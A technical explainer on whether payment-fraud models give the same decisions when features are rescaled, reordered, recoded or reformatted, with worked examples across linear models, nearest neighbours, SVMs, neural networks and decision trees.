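# Robustness of fraud-detection models to feature scaling, column reordering and encoding changes

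## How a fraud model turns a transaction into a decision

Payment card fraud detection means finding the few fraudulent payments among all those that a bank or payment processor handles. Worldwide losses from card fraud rose from 9.84 billion dollars in 2011 to 27.85 billion in 2018, according to industry figures cited in the Fraud Detection Handbook (Le Borgne, Siblini and colleagues, 2022), an online textbook with runnable code. Nobody can inspect millions of payments a day by hand, so banks use models. A model here is a function that assigns a fraud score to each new payment. A computer fits the function's parameters to past payments with known outcomes.

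Most fraud models receive a payment as a row of numbers. Someone has to choose how to represent the payment in that row, such as whether the amount is in dollars or cents, whether the amount or the hour comes first, and whether "restaurant" is coded as 7 or 12. A label-preserving change alters only these choices, so the facts of the payment and the correct answer, fraud or legitimate, stay the same. A robust model gives the same decision before and after the change, but many models do not. Few published experiments measure this problem on fraud data, so much of the evidence comes from tables on other subjects.

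### From payment record to decision

The model is one of five layers of control described in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*. Terminal checks and blocking rules act within milliseconds, before authorisation. Scoring rules and the model then run in near real time and can lead to a blocked card. Human investigators are the last layer.

In the first payment of the Fraud Detection Handbook's simulated dataset, customer 596 pays 57.16 at terminal 3156 at 00:00:31 on 1 April 2018. The Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation* explains that learning algorithms typically need numbers whose order is meaningful. Only the amount meets this requirement. The date is a timestamp, and the identifiers are numbers with no meaningful order (terminal 3548 is not "larger" than terminal 1983). The Handbook's code therefore calculates features, the model's input columns,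 from the raw fields. Some of this payment's feature values are listed below, with the convention behind each.

| Feature | Value | Convention behind the number |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 57.16 | Whole currency units, not cents |
| Weekend flag | 1 | Days run from Monday = 0; 5 and 6 are the weekend |
| Night flag | 1 | Clock and time zone of the timestamp |
| Customer's payments in the last day | 1 | The current payment counts |
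| Customer's average amount in the last day | 57.16 | Same unit as the amount |
| Terminal's share of frauds, one-day window a week earlier | 0 | A fraction, not a percentage; 0 also stands for "no history" |

Some of these conventions are easy to get wrong even with the documentation at hand. The Handbook's text defines night as midnight to 6 a.m., but its code checks whether the hour is at most 6, so a payment at 06:40 counts as a night payment. An engineer who rebuilt the feature from the text would get a different value for that payment in live scoring than in training (training-serving skew). Units can also be mismatched, because four columns hold amounts of money, one for the payment and three for the customer's averages over one, seven and thirty days. If only the payment amount is converted to cents, an ordinary payment looks a hundred times larger than the customer's averages.

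The next step is scaling, usually by standardisation, which replaces a value x with (x − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that column in the training data. If m = 50 and s = 40, a payment of 57.16 becomes 0.18, but the same payment recorded in cents, 5716, becomes 141.65. Standardisation therefore does not correct for a change of unit as long as the system keeps the old m and s.

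A category such as merchant type must be encoded as numbers, either as one whole number or as a set of 0/1 columns, one per type. Both encodings depend on a lookup table. If a new version of the table lists the types in a different order, a restaurant payment can reach the model as a supermarket payment without an error message. The Handbook avoids this problem for terminals by replacing each terminal's identifier with its number of payments and the share of those payments that were fraudulent. These values stay the same however the bank numbers its terminals.

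The program then puts the features in a fixed order. The baseline model in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system* takes fifteen features, starting with amount, weekend flag and night flag. Before this step, the values may have had names attached. In Ravelin's *Machine learning for fraud detection*, a fraud-prevention company's account of its own product, merchants send each event as JSON, a text format that pairs every value with a name. In a bare list of numbers, only position shows which feature a value belongs to, so the model uses whichever value comes first as the amount.

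The model is a function h(x, θ) of the feature list x and the fitted parameters θ. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*, its output may be a class, a probability between 0 and 1, or a risk score on another scale. Ravelin's scores, for example, run from 1 to 100. The bank blocks a payment or sends it for review if the score is above a decision threshold. The threshold must use the same scale as the score, since every score on a scale of 1 to 100 is above 0.9.

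According to *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026), a single threshold is rare in practice. Deng's framework uses two thresholds, approving payments that score at or below the lower one, blocking those at or above the upper one, and sending the rest to an analyst. In one period of online-payment data in Deng's experiments, the rule approved every payment with a score up to 0.0373. That covered 2,777 of 3,267 payments; the other 490 went to review, and none were blocked automatically. With the lower threshold so close to zero, a shift of one or two hundredths in the score can be enough to change whether a payment is approved or sent to review.

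Other teams rank cases by score and investigate the highest. The Handbook assumes that investigators can check 100 cards a day and selects the 100 with the highest scores. Raising every score by the same amount does not change which cards are selected, whereas under a fixed threshold it produces more alarms.

### The kinds of model

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. The weight on the amount depends on whether the training data records amounts in dollars or cents. Nearest-neighbour methods, which have no such weights, find the stored payments closest to the new one and use the share of frauds among them as the score. Distance is usually the square root of the summed squared differences between features, so a column with large numbers can dominate it.

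A decision tree applies a sequence of yes/no tests, each to one feature. A small tree in the Fraud Detection Handbook, trained on one week of simulated payments, splits payments at an amount of 218.67, close to the 220 that the simulator used to generate one type of fraud. The first test payment, 42.32, falls below this cut-off and gets a fraud probability of 0.0035, because 236 of the 66,734 training payments in the same branch were frauds. Entered in cents, the same payment is 4232, well above the cut-off. Another tree, described in the Handbook's *Real-world data* and trained on real card data, flags payments where the terminal's 30-day fraud share exceeds 0.075 and the customer has made more than 13.5 payments in a day. A fraud share of half a percent would pass the first of these tests if it were entered as 0.5 instead of 0.005. Boosted trees add up many small trees, each fitted to correct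 the errors of the ones before it. XGBoost and LightGBM are two common programs that build them.

Neural networks pass the feature list through several layers of weighted sums with a non-linear step between them. Every input position has its own weights in the first layer. A tabular foundation model is a pretrained neural network that takes a labelled table as input and classifies new rows without further training. *TabPFN* (2022) introduced an early example for small tables. A general language model can do something similar if a program writes the row out as text, for instance "amount: 57.16, hour: 0, merchant: restaurant". The feature names then stay with the values, but the wording, phrase order and number format become part of the input.

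Accuracy alone may not be enough to choose between these models. On the Handbook's simulated test week, with 58,264 payments and 385 frauds, XGBoost scored higher than logistic regression on average precision, a summary of alarm quality across thresholds (0.639 against 0.606). But of the 100 cards each model ranked highest each day, slightly more of logistic regression's were compromised (29.1% against 27.3%). One simulated week is limited evidence, but these differences are small enough that sensitivity to formatting can also be considered.

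### Invariance, and three situations that look alike

Let f be the scoring function of a trained model, x a row of features and T a label-preserving change such as dollars to cents. The model is invariant under T if, for every row,

f(T(x)) = f(x).

If a transaction's score stays the same after a change in feature scaling, column order or encoding, its decision does too. But a score can change without crossing the decision threshold, so the flip rate, the share of transactions whose decision differs after the change, can be zero even when scores differ.

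The formula describes a fixed-model change, in which the trained model stays the same and only the data it scores are rewritten. Suppose a logistic regression has a constant of −5, a weight of 0.01 on the amount in the first column and a weight of 0.8 on the night flag in the second. Our payment gives −5 + 0.57 + 0.8 = −3.63, a fraud probability of about 2.6%. Swapping the two columns changes the sum to −5 + 0.01 + 45.73 = 40.74, a fraud probability of almost 100%. This is expected and not a fault in the model, because it applies its weights by column position.

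In a refit change, the training data and the scored data are rewritten in the same way and the model is trained again. Write A for the learning algorithm, D for the training set and A(D) for the model that results. Refit invariance is then

A(T(D))(T(x)) = A(D)(x).

If the model is trained on the changed data, swapping the columns should be harmless, because training puts the weight of 0.8 on the first column and 0.01 on the second. Switching to cents can also be harmless, with the weight of 0.01 becoming 0.0001, although a training penalty on large weights would alter that result.

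An algorithm can pass the second test while every model it produces fails the first. *Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning* (2022) gives the example of kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new row and each training row. If the similarity depends only on the inner product of the two rows, rotating both leaves it unchanged, but rotating only the new row changes it.

Much of the theory concerns rotations, which use an orthogonal matrix to replace the columns with mixtures of them. The idea of a rotationally invariant learner goes back to Ng's *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, and *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) explains why gradient descent can have this property. Rotating the training rows by a matrix U also rotates the gradient by U, so the weights w become Uw at every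 step, and the inner product of Uw with Ux equals that of w with x. Reordering columns is an orthogonal transformation, so any learner that is invariant in this sense passes the refit test for column order. Rescaling one column is not orthogonal, so the argument does not cover it.

A model unaffected by mixing the columns is also unaffected by reordering them, but trees show that the reverse is not true. Column order makes little difference to trees, but each test in a tree uses a single column, so mixing the columns hurts performance. When *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) compared models on general benchmark tables whose columns had been mixed by random rotation, only the ResNet, a type of neural network, was unaffected. In a similar experiment in *TabPFN*, LightGBM lost most of its predictive accuracy, an ordinary neural network was unaffected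 and TabPFN did slightly worse. Neither result comes from fraud data. Both also measure overall performance, and two models with equal performance can still disagree on individual payments. When training starts from random weights, the refit formula can hold only on average over runs, so some decisions will differ between runs even on unchanged data. The re-run rate is the share of decisions that differ in this way.

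The remaining situation is a change in a table that the model reads as context, which is how tabular foundation models work. The notation of *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) fits it well: ŷ(x | X, y) is the prediction for row x given labelled rows X with labels y. Invariance then means

ŷ(T(x) | T(X), y) = ŷ(x | X, y).

Changing the labelled rows along with the new row resembles a refit, but no training takes place. The parameters are fixed in pretraining, so whether a column swap is harmless depends on how the network handles column positions. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) finds components that break column invariance in both TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two models of this type. If a program changes only the new row, that row no longer matches the format of the table, and the case is closer to a fixed-model change.

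### The European card data and the cost of small shifts

Much of the public research on card fraud uses one dataset of 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013. Of these, 492 (0.172%) were fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *creditcard*, describe columns V1 to V28 as principal components, which are weighted mixtures of raw features that they could not release for confidentiality reasons. Only Time, in seconds since the first payment, and Amount, with no currency stated, are in their original form.

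This limits what the dataset can show about formatting. A tester can convert Amount to cents, convert Time to hours, or shuffle the columns. But multiplying V1 by 100 doesn't correspond to any change of unit that a bank would meet, and the inputs include no merchant type to recode. Principal components also come from a rotation of the raw features, possibly with some components dropped. If the rotation results above carry over, trees may be at a greater disadvantage here than on a bank's own columns. OpenML, the repository that hosts this copy, also marks Time as a row identifier. Software that drops it leaves the model with one fewer input and moves every later column up by one position.

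Because fraud is rare, a small shift in scores can greatly reduce the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose a system flags 500 of these payments and 400 of them are frauds, so 80% of its alarms are correct. If a formatting change then pushes 0.1% of the legitimate payments over the threshold, it adds 284 false alarms. The share of correct alarms falls to 51%, while overall accuracy drops by only a tenth of a percentage point. Commercial systems also reject only a small share of payments, and Ravelin puts its clients' typical acceptance rate above 98 or 99%.

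Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, measured an effect of this kind on the European data. They scored test sets of 1,000 payments, 100 of them frauds, with an outlier detector, then applied a statistical procedure meant to keep false alarms to at most 10% of flagged payments on average. Altering the scores of five legitimate payments raised the average share of false alarms from 8% to 17%, and altering twenty raised it from 9% to 31%. They chose those payments deliberately, knowing the true labels, and fraud was far more common in their test sets than in the full data. An accidental change of unit would not target the most damaging payments in this way, but it would usually affect every row.

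## Deciding which changes should leave the decision alone

Anyone testing a fraud model's robustness needs a written list of changes that must not affect its decisions. Each entry should give the exact transformation and the condition under which it leaves the facts of the payment the same. Without the condition, a tester may count a changed decision as an error when the payment itself has changed.

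### The recoverability test

A change qualifies for the list if someone who has only the new row and its stated conventions can recover the original record exactly. The conventions include units, time zones, column names, code tables and anything else a reader needs to interpret the row. Write c for the conventions stated with the new row and R for the procedure that reads a row according to them. The change T passes if

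R(T(x), c) = x

for every record x that can occur.

Suppose a customer pays $9 and the data supplier sends 900. If the supplier also states that amounts are now in cents, R divides by 100 and returns $9. If the documented unit is still dollars, R returns $900, which is a different transaction. Multiplying a column by 100 is therefore harmless only if the stated unit changes too.

A change that passes the test preserves the label, because whether a payment is fraudulent depends on what happened, not on how the data is stored. The new row also contains exactly the same information as the old one, so the probability of fraud given the row is the same.

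The closest published list of this kind comes from a different task, in which language models answer questions about spreadsheets. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve kinds of edit that should leave the correct answer unchanged. When an edit rewrites values or converts units, the rules require an inverse conversion to check the result. Ten experts reviewed the edited tables that had passed automated checks and accepted about 86% of them. That figure also covers edits meant to make a question unanswerable, but it suggests that even carefully designed edits sometimes don't have the intended effect.

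### Units and starting points

A unit change multiplies a column by a positive constant, x' = ax, with a = 100 for dollars to cents. Shi and colleagues require an explicit original unit, the same conversion for every non-missing value, and an updated unit label. A payment table with several currencies needs more care because the factor depends on the currency. One Kuwaiti dinar is 1,000 fils, while a payment of 5,000 yen stays 5,000 because the yen has no smaller unit in use.

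Software can also introduce an error into an exact conversion. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.29 × 100 gives 28.999999999999996. A program that cuts off the decimals stores $0.29 as 28 cents, the same value it stores for $0.28. Rounding to the nearest cent avoids the error.

Changing amounts from dollars to cents should leave the decision alone, but a model that receives only the number cannot meet this requirement by itself. If its score f satisfied f(100x) = f(x) for every amount x, a $9 payment and a $900 payment would get the same score, and the amount would be of little use for finding fraud. The requirement therefore has to apply either to the whole system, including a step that reads the unit and converts cents back to dollars, or to a model that engineers have retrained on cents.

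Currency conversion at daily rates differs from an ordinary unit change because its factor depends on the date. Suppose a euro is worth $1.10 on Monday and $1.08 on Tuesday. A payment of €50.00 on Monday becomes $55.00, and one of €50.50 on Tuesday becomes $54.54, so the conversion reverses their order. Even a model that uses only the order of the amounts could change its decision. A reader with the dates and the rate table can undo the conversion only if the results are unrounded. At 0.92 euros to the dollar, $0.06 and $0.07 both round to €0.06. Shi and colleagues exclude exchange rates, which is the safer default. A bank that needs this conversion should give it a separate entry that names the rate table.

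A shift of origin adds a constant, x' = x + b, and mostly concerns timestamps. The simulated payment made at 00:00:31 on 1 April 2018 has the timestamp 1,522,540,831 if its clock time is in UTC and seconds are counted from the start of 1970. Its timestamp is 31 if they are counted from the start of that April. The change is harmless if the new starting point is recorded. The Time column in the European card data does not meet this condition, because the dataset does not give the clock time of its first payment, so nobody can tell from the column which payments took place at night.

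Time zones cause subtler errors. In New York the same payment took place at 20:00:31 on 31 March, so a system that switches to local time without adjusting its features changes the night flag from 1 to 0. Local times also repeat for an hour when the clocks go back in autumn, so a payment at 01:30 that night could belong to either hour unless the row includes the offset from UTC. If the feature is the hour of the day, adding an hour turns 23 into 0. That reverses the order of some values, so it is more like renumbering 24 categories than shifting a number.

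Published tests often combine the two operations. Saha and Kanewala (2019), in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, replace x with kx + b, where k is not zero, in both the training and the test data and expect the same predictions. This is a metamorphic relation, a rule for how output should respond to a given change of input. Their rule allows a negative k, which can be undone but reverses the order of the amounts, so it goes beyond any change of unit. *TabMF* (2026), which tests how well a program can retrieve a dataset after its columns have changed, draws a separate factor between 0.2 and 5 for each column. That range is too narrow for payment data because it excludes conversions from dollars to cents (100) and from seconds to hours (1/3600).

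### Monotone changes

A monotone change replaces x with g(x), where g is strictly increasing, so a larger amount stays larger. Engineers often take logarithms of amounts because a few very large payments would otherwise dominate the column. The plain logarithm is undefined at zero, so it can't be used on a table that contains zero-amount card checks. The function ln(1 + x) works for all amounts from zero upwards, but not for a refund recorded as −20.

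Squaring is a worse choice for a column with refunds, since −20 and 20 both become 400. The version in *TabMF* avoids this. It divides x by the column's standard deviation to get t, raises the absolute value of t to a power between 0.5 and 2, and restores the sign. Anyone who knows the standard deviation and the power can reverse every step.

Storing a log-transformed amount with too few decimals also loses information. For a payment x of $57.16, ln(1 + x) is about 4.0632. If the database keeps only 4.06, reversing the formula gives $56.97. With enough decimals, the recovered amount rounds to the correct cent.

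### Column order, names and category codes

A column permutation, x' = Px, uses a matrix P to reorder the columns without changing their values. *Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability* (2025) gives the usual reason for expecting a model to tolerate this: table columns, unlike pixels in an image, have no spatial order. The information is preserved as long as each value keeps its column name or the new order is recorded. An unrecorded swap of two money columns does not belong on the list of changes that should leave the decision alone, because both columns hold plausible numbers and nobody can tell which is which. The list should also include the number of orders it covers, since fifteen features can be arranged in about 1.3 trillion ways.

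Renaming a column is harmless if the new name means the same thing and fits no other column. Shi and colleagues do not count two names as synonyms if both could appear in the same table as different columns. By that standard, "amount" can become "payment amount", but "billed amount" is risky because a card payment abroad has one amount in the merchant's currency and another on the customer's bill. An ambiguous name can mislead even a capable model. In one of their deliberately broken tables, two columns had the header "Total Score" but differed in 399 rows. GPT-5.5 counted the differences, then used one of the columns without asking which was right.

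Renumbering categories replaces each code k with π(k), where π is one-to-one. For example, restaurants might change from 7 to 12 and supermarkets from 12 to 7. This should not change the decision, provided the reader has the new lookup table and knows which rows use it. Replacing a whole-number code with a set of 0/1 columns should not change the decision either. But the decision may change if a supplier merges "café" with "restaurant", or if a program gives every unfamiliar merchant type the code for "other", because no table can restore the lost distinctions.

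### The format of a row

The same payment can be written as a line of comma-separated values, as JSON or as a sentence for a language model. Switching between these formats can change the notation. For example, 57.16 may become "57,16", a fraud share of 0.005 may become "0.5%", and a flag of 1 may become "yes". These changes should not affect the decision if each value can be read only one way. The date 03/04/2018 is ambiguous unless the order of day and month is stated, and "1,234" is ambiguous unless the decimal sign is stated.

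If a spreadsheet turns the merchant code "0742" into 742, a reader can restore the zero as long as every code has four digits. If codes vary in length, "01" and "1" may be different merchant types, and dropping the zero merges them. Shi and colleagues count any change from "01" to 1 as a failure. This rule is stricter than necessary when the zero can be restored, but it is easier to check automatically.

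### Missing values, rounding and bins

Writing missing values as 0 makes them indistinguishable from true zeros. In the Fraud Detection Handbook, for example, a terminal's fraud share is 0 both when the terminal has no history and when its past transactions include no fraud. A separate marker distinguishes the two cases. In a column that is never negative, −1 works if the documentation says that it means "missing".

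Rounding and binning lose information in a similar way. In the Handbook's simulated data, one rule labels every payment above 220 as fraud. Rounded to the nearest 50, a legitimate payment of 215 and a fraudulent one of 224 both become 200. Their labels haven't changed, but no model could classify both correctly from the rounded amount alone.

Some lossy changes do no harm in practice. For example, deleting a random reference number probably won't affect any decision. Passing the recoverability test is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a change to be harmless. A team can keep a second list of lossy changes, for which it should limit how many decisions may differ rather than require identical decisions.

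### Why the same facts can still get different scores

Recoverability concerns what a row contains, not how easily a model can use it. If T is reversible, the old and new rows have the same mutual information with the fraud label, meaning that they reveal the same amount about it. Processing a row cannot increase its mutual information with the label, and each version can be computed from the other, so neither can have more than the other.

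This equality holds for an ideal observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, consider an observer restricted to a family V of prediction functions. They define usable information as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average prediction error, measured by log loss, that any function in V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach with X. Their example is encryption. A plain text and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with any label, but a text classifier gets almost nothing from the encrypted one. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) uses this idea to measure how hard a dataset is for a given family of models.

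For a simpler case, suppose there are six merchant types, coded 1 to 6, fraud occurs only at types 1, 2 and 3, and V contains only rules with a single cut. A cut at 3.5 separates the risky types from the rest. If the types are renumbered so that the risky ones become 1, 3 and 5, no single cut can separate them, but a tree with five cuts still can.

Experiments outside fraud detection show such differences between real models. Shi and colleagues tested eight language models on altered tables. The most robust, Claude-Sonnet-5, still failed on an average of 9.1% of altered tables when it had answered the original question correctly. Some of those failures may be ordinary variation between runs, which their measure does not subtract. *TRL-Bench* (2026) compared table-reading networks' internal representations of a column before and after it was rewritten. Rewriting the column's content in an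 equivalent form changed the representations more than using synonyms or abbreviations in its name did. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* reports that column order affects TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 but, apart from numerical noise, not Mitra.

The list should be limited to reversible changes that could happen in the system concerned. Recoverability alone is too broad a test, because an encrypted row would pass if the key were among the stated conventions, yet nobody would expect a fraud model to score it.

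### Falsified features

Fraudsters also change the numbers that reach a model, but they do so by changing the facts. *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) defines falsification as the cheapest change that makes a model misclassify a transaction while its true label stays the same. A change therefore belongs on the list only if it leaves both the label and the facts unchanged.

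They name three features of falsification: the changes can be large, they take money or time, and the fraudster makes them for profit. On the market they describe, an account about six months old cost around $42, twice the price of a new one. Buying the older account changes the account age in the row, and a unit label or code table can't reverse that change.

Requiring the same score at every account age would not make sense either, because the model would have to ignore a feature that may be good evidence about everyone who has not bought an account. GAMER, the defence that Tan and colleagues propose, gives up some of this kind of evidence. One of its two models uses each feature only with a certain probability, which is lower for features that are cheap and profitable to falsify, while the other uses all features. When their scores differ widely, the system treats this as a sign of possible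 falsification and relies on the first model.

GAMER raised the F1 score of a LightGBM model from 0.534 to 0.666 on two months of real payments. F1 combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On a public fraud dataset without any attack, GAMER lowered a neural network's F1 score from 0.830 to 0.801. Protecting a model against false information can therefore reduce its accuracy when the data is genuine, whereas converting cents back to dollars does not.

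Small numerical changes can be falsifications too. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) altered fraudulent payments in the European card data to mislead a logistic regression, and the share it caught fell from 92% to 56%. One payment's amount was changed from 19.73 to 17.53. If a supplier subtracted the same 2.20 from every amount and said so, that would be a shift of origin, but subtracting it only from selected payments, with no change in the conventions, makes them different payments.

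### A specification for one payment model

The list should also record who can cause each change, because this affects which rows change. An engineer or a data supplier usually changes a whole column. A customer's device may send local time or a decimal comma in only some rows, so each row has to record which format it uses. An attacker can falsify facts, but may also exploit formatting. If customers can choose between two equivalent formats and one gets lower fraud scores, a fraudster can lower their score just by switching to it.

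A hypothetical card issuer's model has five inputs: the payment amount and the customer's 30-day average amount, both in dollars and never negative; the time in seconds since the start of 1970 UTC; the merchant type; and the account age in days. In the table, "same decision" applies to the whole system, including the step that reads the conventions. For the retrained model, the flip rate should be no higher than the re-run rate.

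| Change | Transformation | Condition | Who can cause it | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars to cents | x' = 100x in both money columns | Unit label changes; whole cents | Supplier, engineer | Same decision |
| New time origin | t' = t − 1,522,540,800 | New origin on record | Supplier, engineer | Same decision |
| Local time | t' = t + offset | Offset from UTC in every row | Customer's device | Same decision |
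| Logarithm of amounts | x' = ln(1 + x) | Enough decimals to recover the cent | Engineer | Flip rate no higher than re-run rate after retraining |
| New column order | x' = Px, any of 120 orders | Names or new order supplied | Supplier, engineer | Same decision |
| Renamed column | "amount" to "payment amount" | Name fits no other column | Supplier, engineer | Same decision |
| Renumbered merchant types | k' = π(k), one-to-one | Version of code table stated | Supplier, engineer | Same decision |
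| New row format | Comma-separated values to JSON; "57.16" to "57,16" | Decimal sign, date order and missing-value marker stated | Supplier, customer's device | Same decision |
| Daily currency conversion | x' = r(date) · x | Not a constant factor | Supplier, engineer | Off the list; separate entry if needed |
| Missing written as 0 | Missing and 0 both become 0 | Not recoverable | Supplier, engineer | Off the list; reject or repair |
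| Whole dollars | x' = x rounded to a whole number | Not recoverable | Supplier, engineer | Off the list; limit on changed decisions |
| $9 sent as $900 | x' = 100x, unit still dollars | Different payment | Anyone who can alter the amount | Off the list; decision may change |
| Purchased older account | New account age | Different facts | Attacker | Off the list; fraud defences apply |

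## Checking how a change of scale affects each kind of model

### When the trained model stays the same

Suppose a bank trains a logistic regression on amounts in cents and obtains z = −6 + 0.0001 × amount, where the fraud probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The bank flags payments with a probability of at least 0.5. A fraudulent payment of $900 arrives as 90,000, so z = 3 and the probability is 0.95. If the data supplier switches to dollars without warning, the same payment arrives as 900, so z = −5.91, the probability is 0.003 and the payment passes. The model would then miss every fraud below $60,000.

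The opposite mistake, sending cents to a model trained on dollars, causes false alarms. The dollar version of the model has a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.0001 and gives a $9 payment a fraud probability of 0.003. If that payment arrives in cents, as 900, its probability is 0.95, and every payment above $6 scores above 0.5. A bank would probably notice this within minutes because customers would complain, whereas missed frauds can go unnoticed until the chargebacks arrive.

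Multiplying a column by a constant a has the same effect on a fixed linear model as multiplying that column's weight by a. Adding a constant b to the column adds the same amount, b times the weight, to every payment's score z. That can push many payments over a fixed threshold, but it doesn't change their ranking.

When a feature is rescaled without retraining the tree, a payment's score changes only if the new value crosses a split threshold. If amounts arrive in cents instead of dollars, the Fraud Detection Handbook's small tree sends every payment above $2.19 into the branch for large payments. No payment can score higher than the tree's highest leaf, but the tree no longer separates the price of a coffee from that of a television.

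### Refitting models that use distances

If a change of units rescales a feature by a factor of 100, retraining on the new units fixes a logistic regression without a penalty, because the fitted weight changes to cancel that factor. Retraining doesn't fix nearest-neighbour methods, because they have no fitted weight to make this correction.

A model that uses only the nearest neighbour can change its decision when amounts are converted from dollars to cents. For example, it might compare a $100 payment at hour 14 with two stored payments, a legitimate one for $110 at hour 14 and a fraudulent one for $100 at hour 3. The distances are 10 and 11, so the model approves the payment. In cents, the distances are 1,000 and 11, so the model blocks it. Multiplying the amounts by any factor above 1.1 changes the decision, so storing them in a currency worth less than about 91 US cents would also change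 it.

Neither decision is better justified than the other. A one-hour difference counts as much as a one-dollar difference in the first table, but only as much as a one-cent difference in the second. Multiplying every column by the same factor would change neither decision, because every distance would change by that factor.

Results on other tabular data show that rescaling can help or hurt. *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning* (2025) lists nearest neighbours among the methods more sensitive to scaling. Standardising the columns cut the method's mean squared error from 8,571 to 6,924 on household appliance energy data, but raised it from 4.91 to 5.42 on abalone data. *The choice of scaling technique matters for classification performance* (2022) found nearest neighbours less sensitive than other models that compare rows with stored examples. How much the choice of scaling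 matters seems to depend on whether the columns with the largest numbers are the useful ones.

Support vector machines find the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Many of them measure the similarity of two rows with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between the rows and γ sets the kernel's width. With γ = 0.01, the legitimate payment above has a similarity of 0.37 to the new one, and the fraud has a similarity of 0.30. With amounts in cents, the legitimate payment's similarity falls to practically zero, while the fraud's stays at 0.30. Changing γ cannot compensate for rescaling one column, because γ multiplies the whole squared distance. Dividing it by 10,000 restores the legitimate payment's similarity to 0.37 but raises the fraud's to 0.9999, so an eleven-hour difference hardly counts.

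### Refitting with penalties and gradients

Most logistic regressions include a penalty on large weights, and this makes them depend on units even after retraining. Suppose training minimises

loss + (λ/2)w²,

where w is the weight on a column x. Now multiply the column by c and call the new weight w'. The model's sum contains w'(cx) = (cw')x, so its effective weight in the old units is v = cw'. The penalty becomes

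(λ/2)w'² = (λ/2)(v/c)² = (λ/c²)(v²/2).

Multiplying a column by c and retraining is the same as retraining on the old units with λ, the penalty strength for that column's squared weight, divided by c². Converting dollars to cents divides λ by 10,000. If the penalty is on the absolute value of the weight, λ is divided by c. Because this penalty can set weights to exactly zero, a change of unit can add a column to the model or remove one.

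Whether this matters depends on the column. Near the best unpenalised weight v₀, the loss is roughly a parabola with curvature h, and the penalty shrinks the weight to v₀ × h/(h + λ/c²). In a table the size of the European card data, with 492 frauds, h is roughly 491 times the variance of the column if the model starts from the same low fraud probability for every payment. If amounts have a standard deviation of $40, h is about 786,000, so a penalty of λ = 1 has a negligible effect whether amounts are recorded in dollars or cents.

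If a terminal's fraud share is a fraction with a standard deviation of 0.01, h is only 0.049, and the penalty shrinks the weight to about 5% of its unpenalised value. If the share is a percentage, the weight keeps 99.8% of its unpenalised value. Switching from fractions to percentages could therefore bring back a feature that the penalty had almost removed. These figures are rough, because the curvature changes as the weight moves, and they assume that the program sums the loss over all rows. If it averages the loss instead, the same λ is far stronger, and the weight on the amount keeps about 73% of its unpenalised value when the amount is in dollars but nearly all of it when the amount is in cents.

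In a neural network the square of c appears for another reason. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight by the learning rate η times the gradient, and the gradient is proportional to the input. If δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weighted sum, the update after rescaling is w' ← w' − ηδcx. Multiplying both sides by c gives the update of the effective weight:

v ← v − ηc²δx.

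Converting the amount to cents makes each training step change the amount's effective weight by 10,000 times as much. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each gradient by its recent typical size, reduce this factor to roughly 100.

The starting weights cause a further difference because programs draw them at random from a range that does not depend on the units of the data. A starting weight of 0.1 turns an amount of 57.16 into 5.7, and the same amount in cents into 571.6. If the next function levels off for large inputs, as the hyperbolic tangent does, its gradient at 571.6 is practically zero and training can hardly correct the weight. An engineer could reproduce the original network exactly by choosing suitable starting weights and step sizes for each column, but standard software does not do this automatically.

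*The choice of scaling technique matters for classification performance* reports that, on non-fraud data, support vector machines, single-layer perceptrons and multilayer networks were among the models whose performance varied most with the scaling method. Most ensembles of perceptrons were also sensitive to it.

Some models other than trees can also handle a change of units. Gaussian naive Bayes fits a separate mean and variance to each column within each class, so rescaling a column should not affect its predictions, but in practice a rounding fault in the Weka toolkit caused them to change.

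### Refitting trees

The standard claim about trees is that any monotone change leaves them unaffected. For the training rows, this has a short proof.

A test on the amount has the form x ≤ t. If the distinct amounts in the training data are v₁ < v₂ < … < vₘ, every t from vⱼ up to, but not including, vⱼ₊₁ puts the same rows on the left, those with amounts of at most vⱼ. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, but they produce only m − 1 divisions that leave rows on both sides. Google's *Exact splitter for binary classification with numerical features* uses the same observation to explain why a program can search all useful thresholds.

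Applying a strictly increasing function g to the column preserves the order of its values, g(v₁) < g(v₂) < … < g(vₘ). Since x ≤ vⱼ holds exactly when g(x) ≤ g(vⱼ), the m − 1 possible divisions stay the same.

Common measures of a split's quality, such as information gain, depend only on the labels in the two groups. Each way of dividing the rows therefore has the same quality after the change of scale, and the algorithm chooses the same one if it breaks ties the same way. The same argument applies within each group, so the tree has the same branches, the same training rows in every leaf and the same scores for those rows. This is also true of boosted trees, because the training errors that each new tree has to correct are unchanged.

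The proof also covers a refinement to C4.5, a widely used tree program, that Quinlan described in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*. Quinlan found that C4.5 favoured numeric columns with many distinct values, because they offer more thresholds to choose from. He therefore subtracted log₂(N − 1)/|D| from the gain of each split on a numeric column, where N is the number of distinct values in the column and |D| is the number of rows. A strictly monotone change of scale does not alter N or |D|, so the amount subtracted stays the same.

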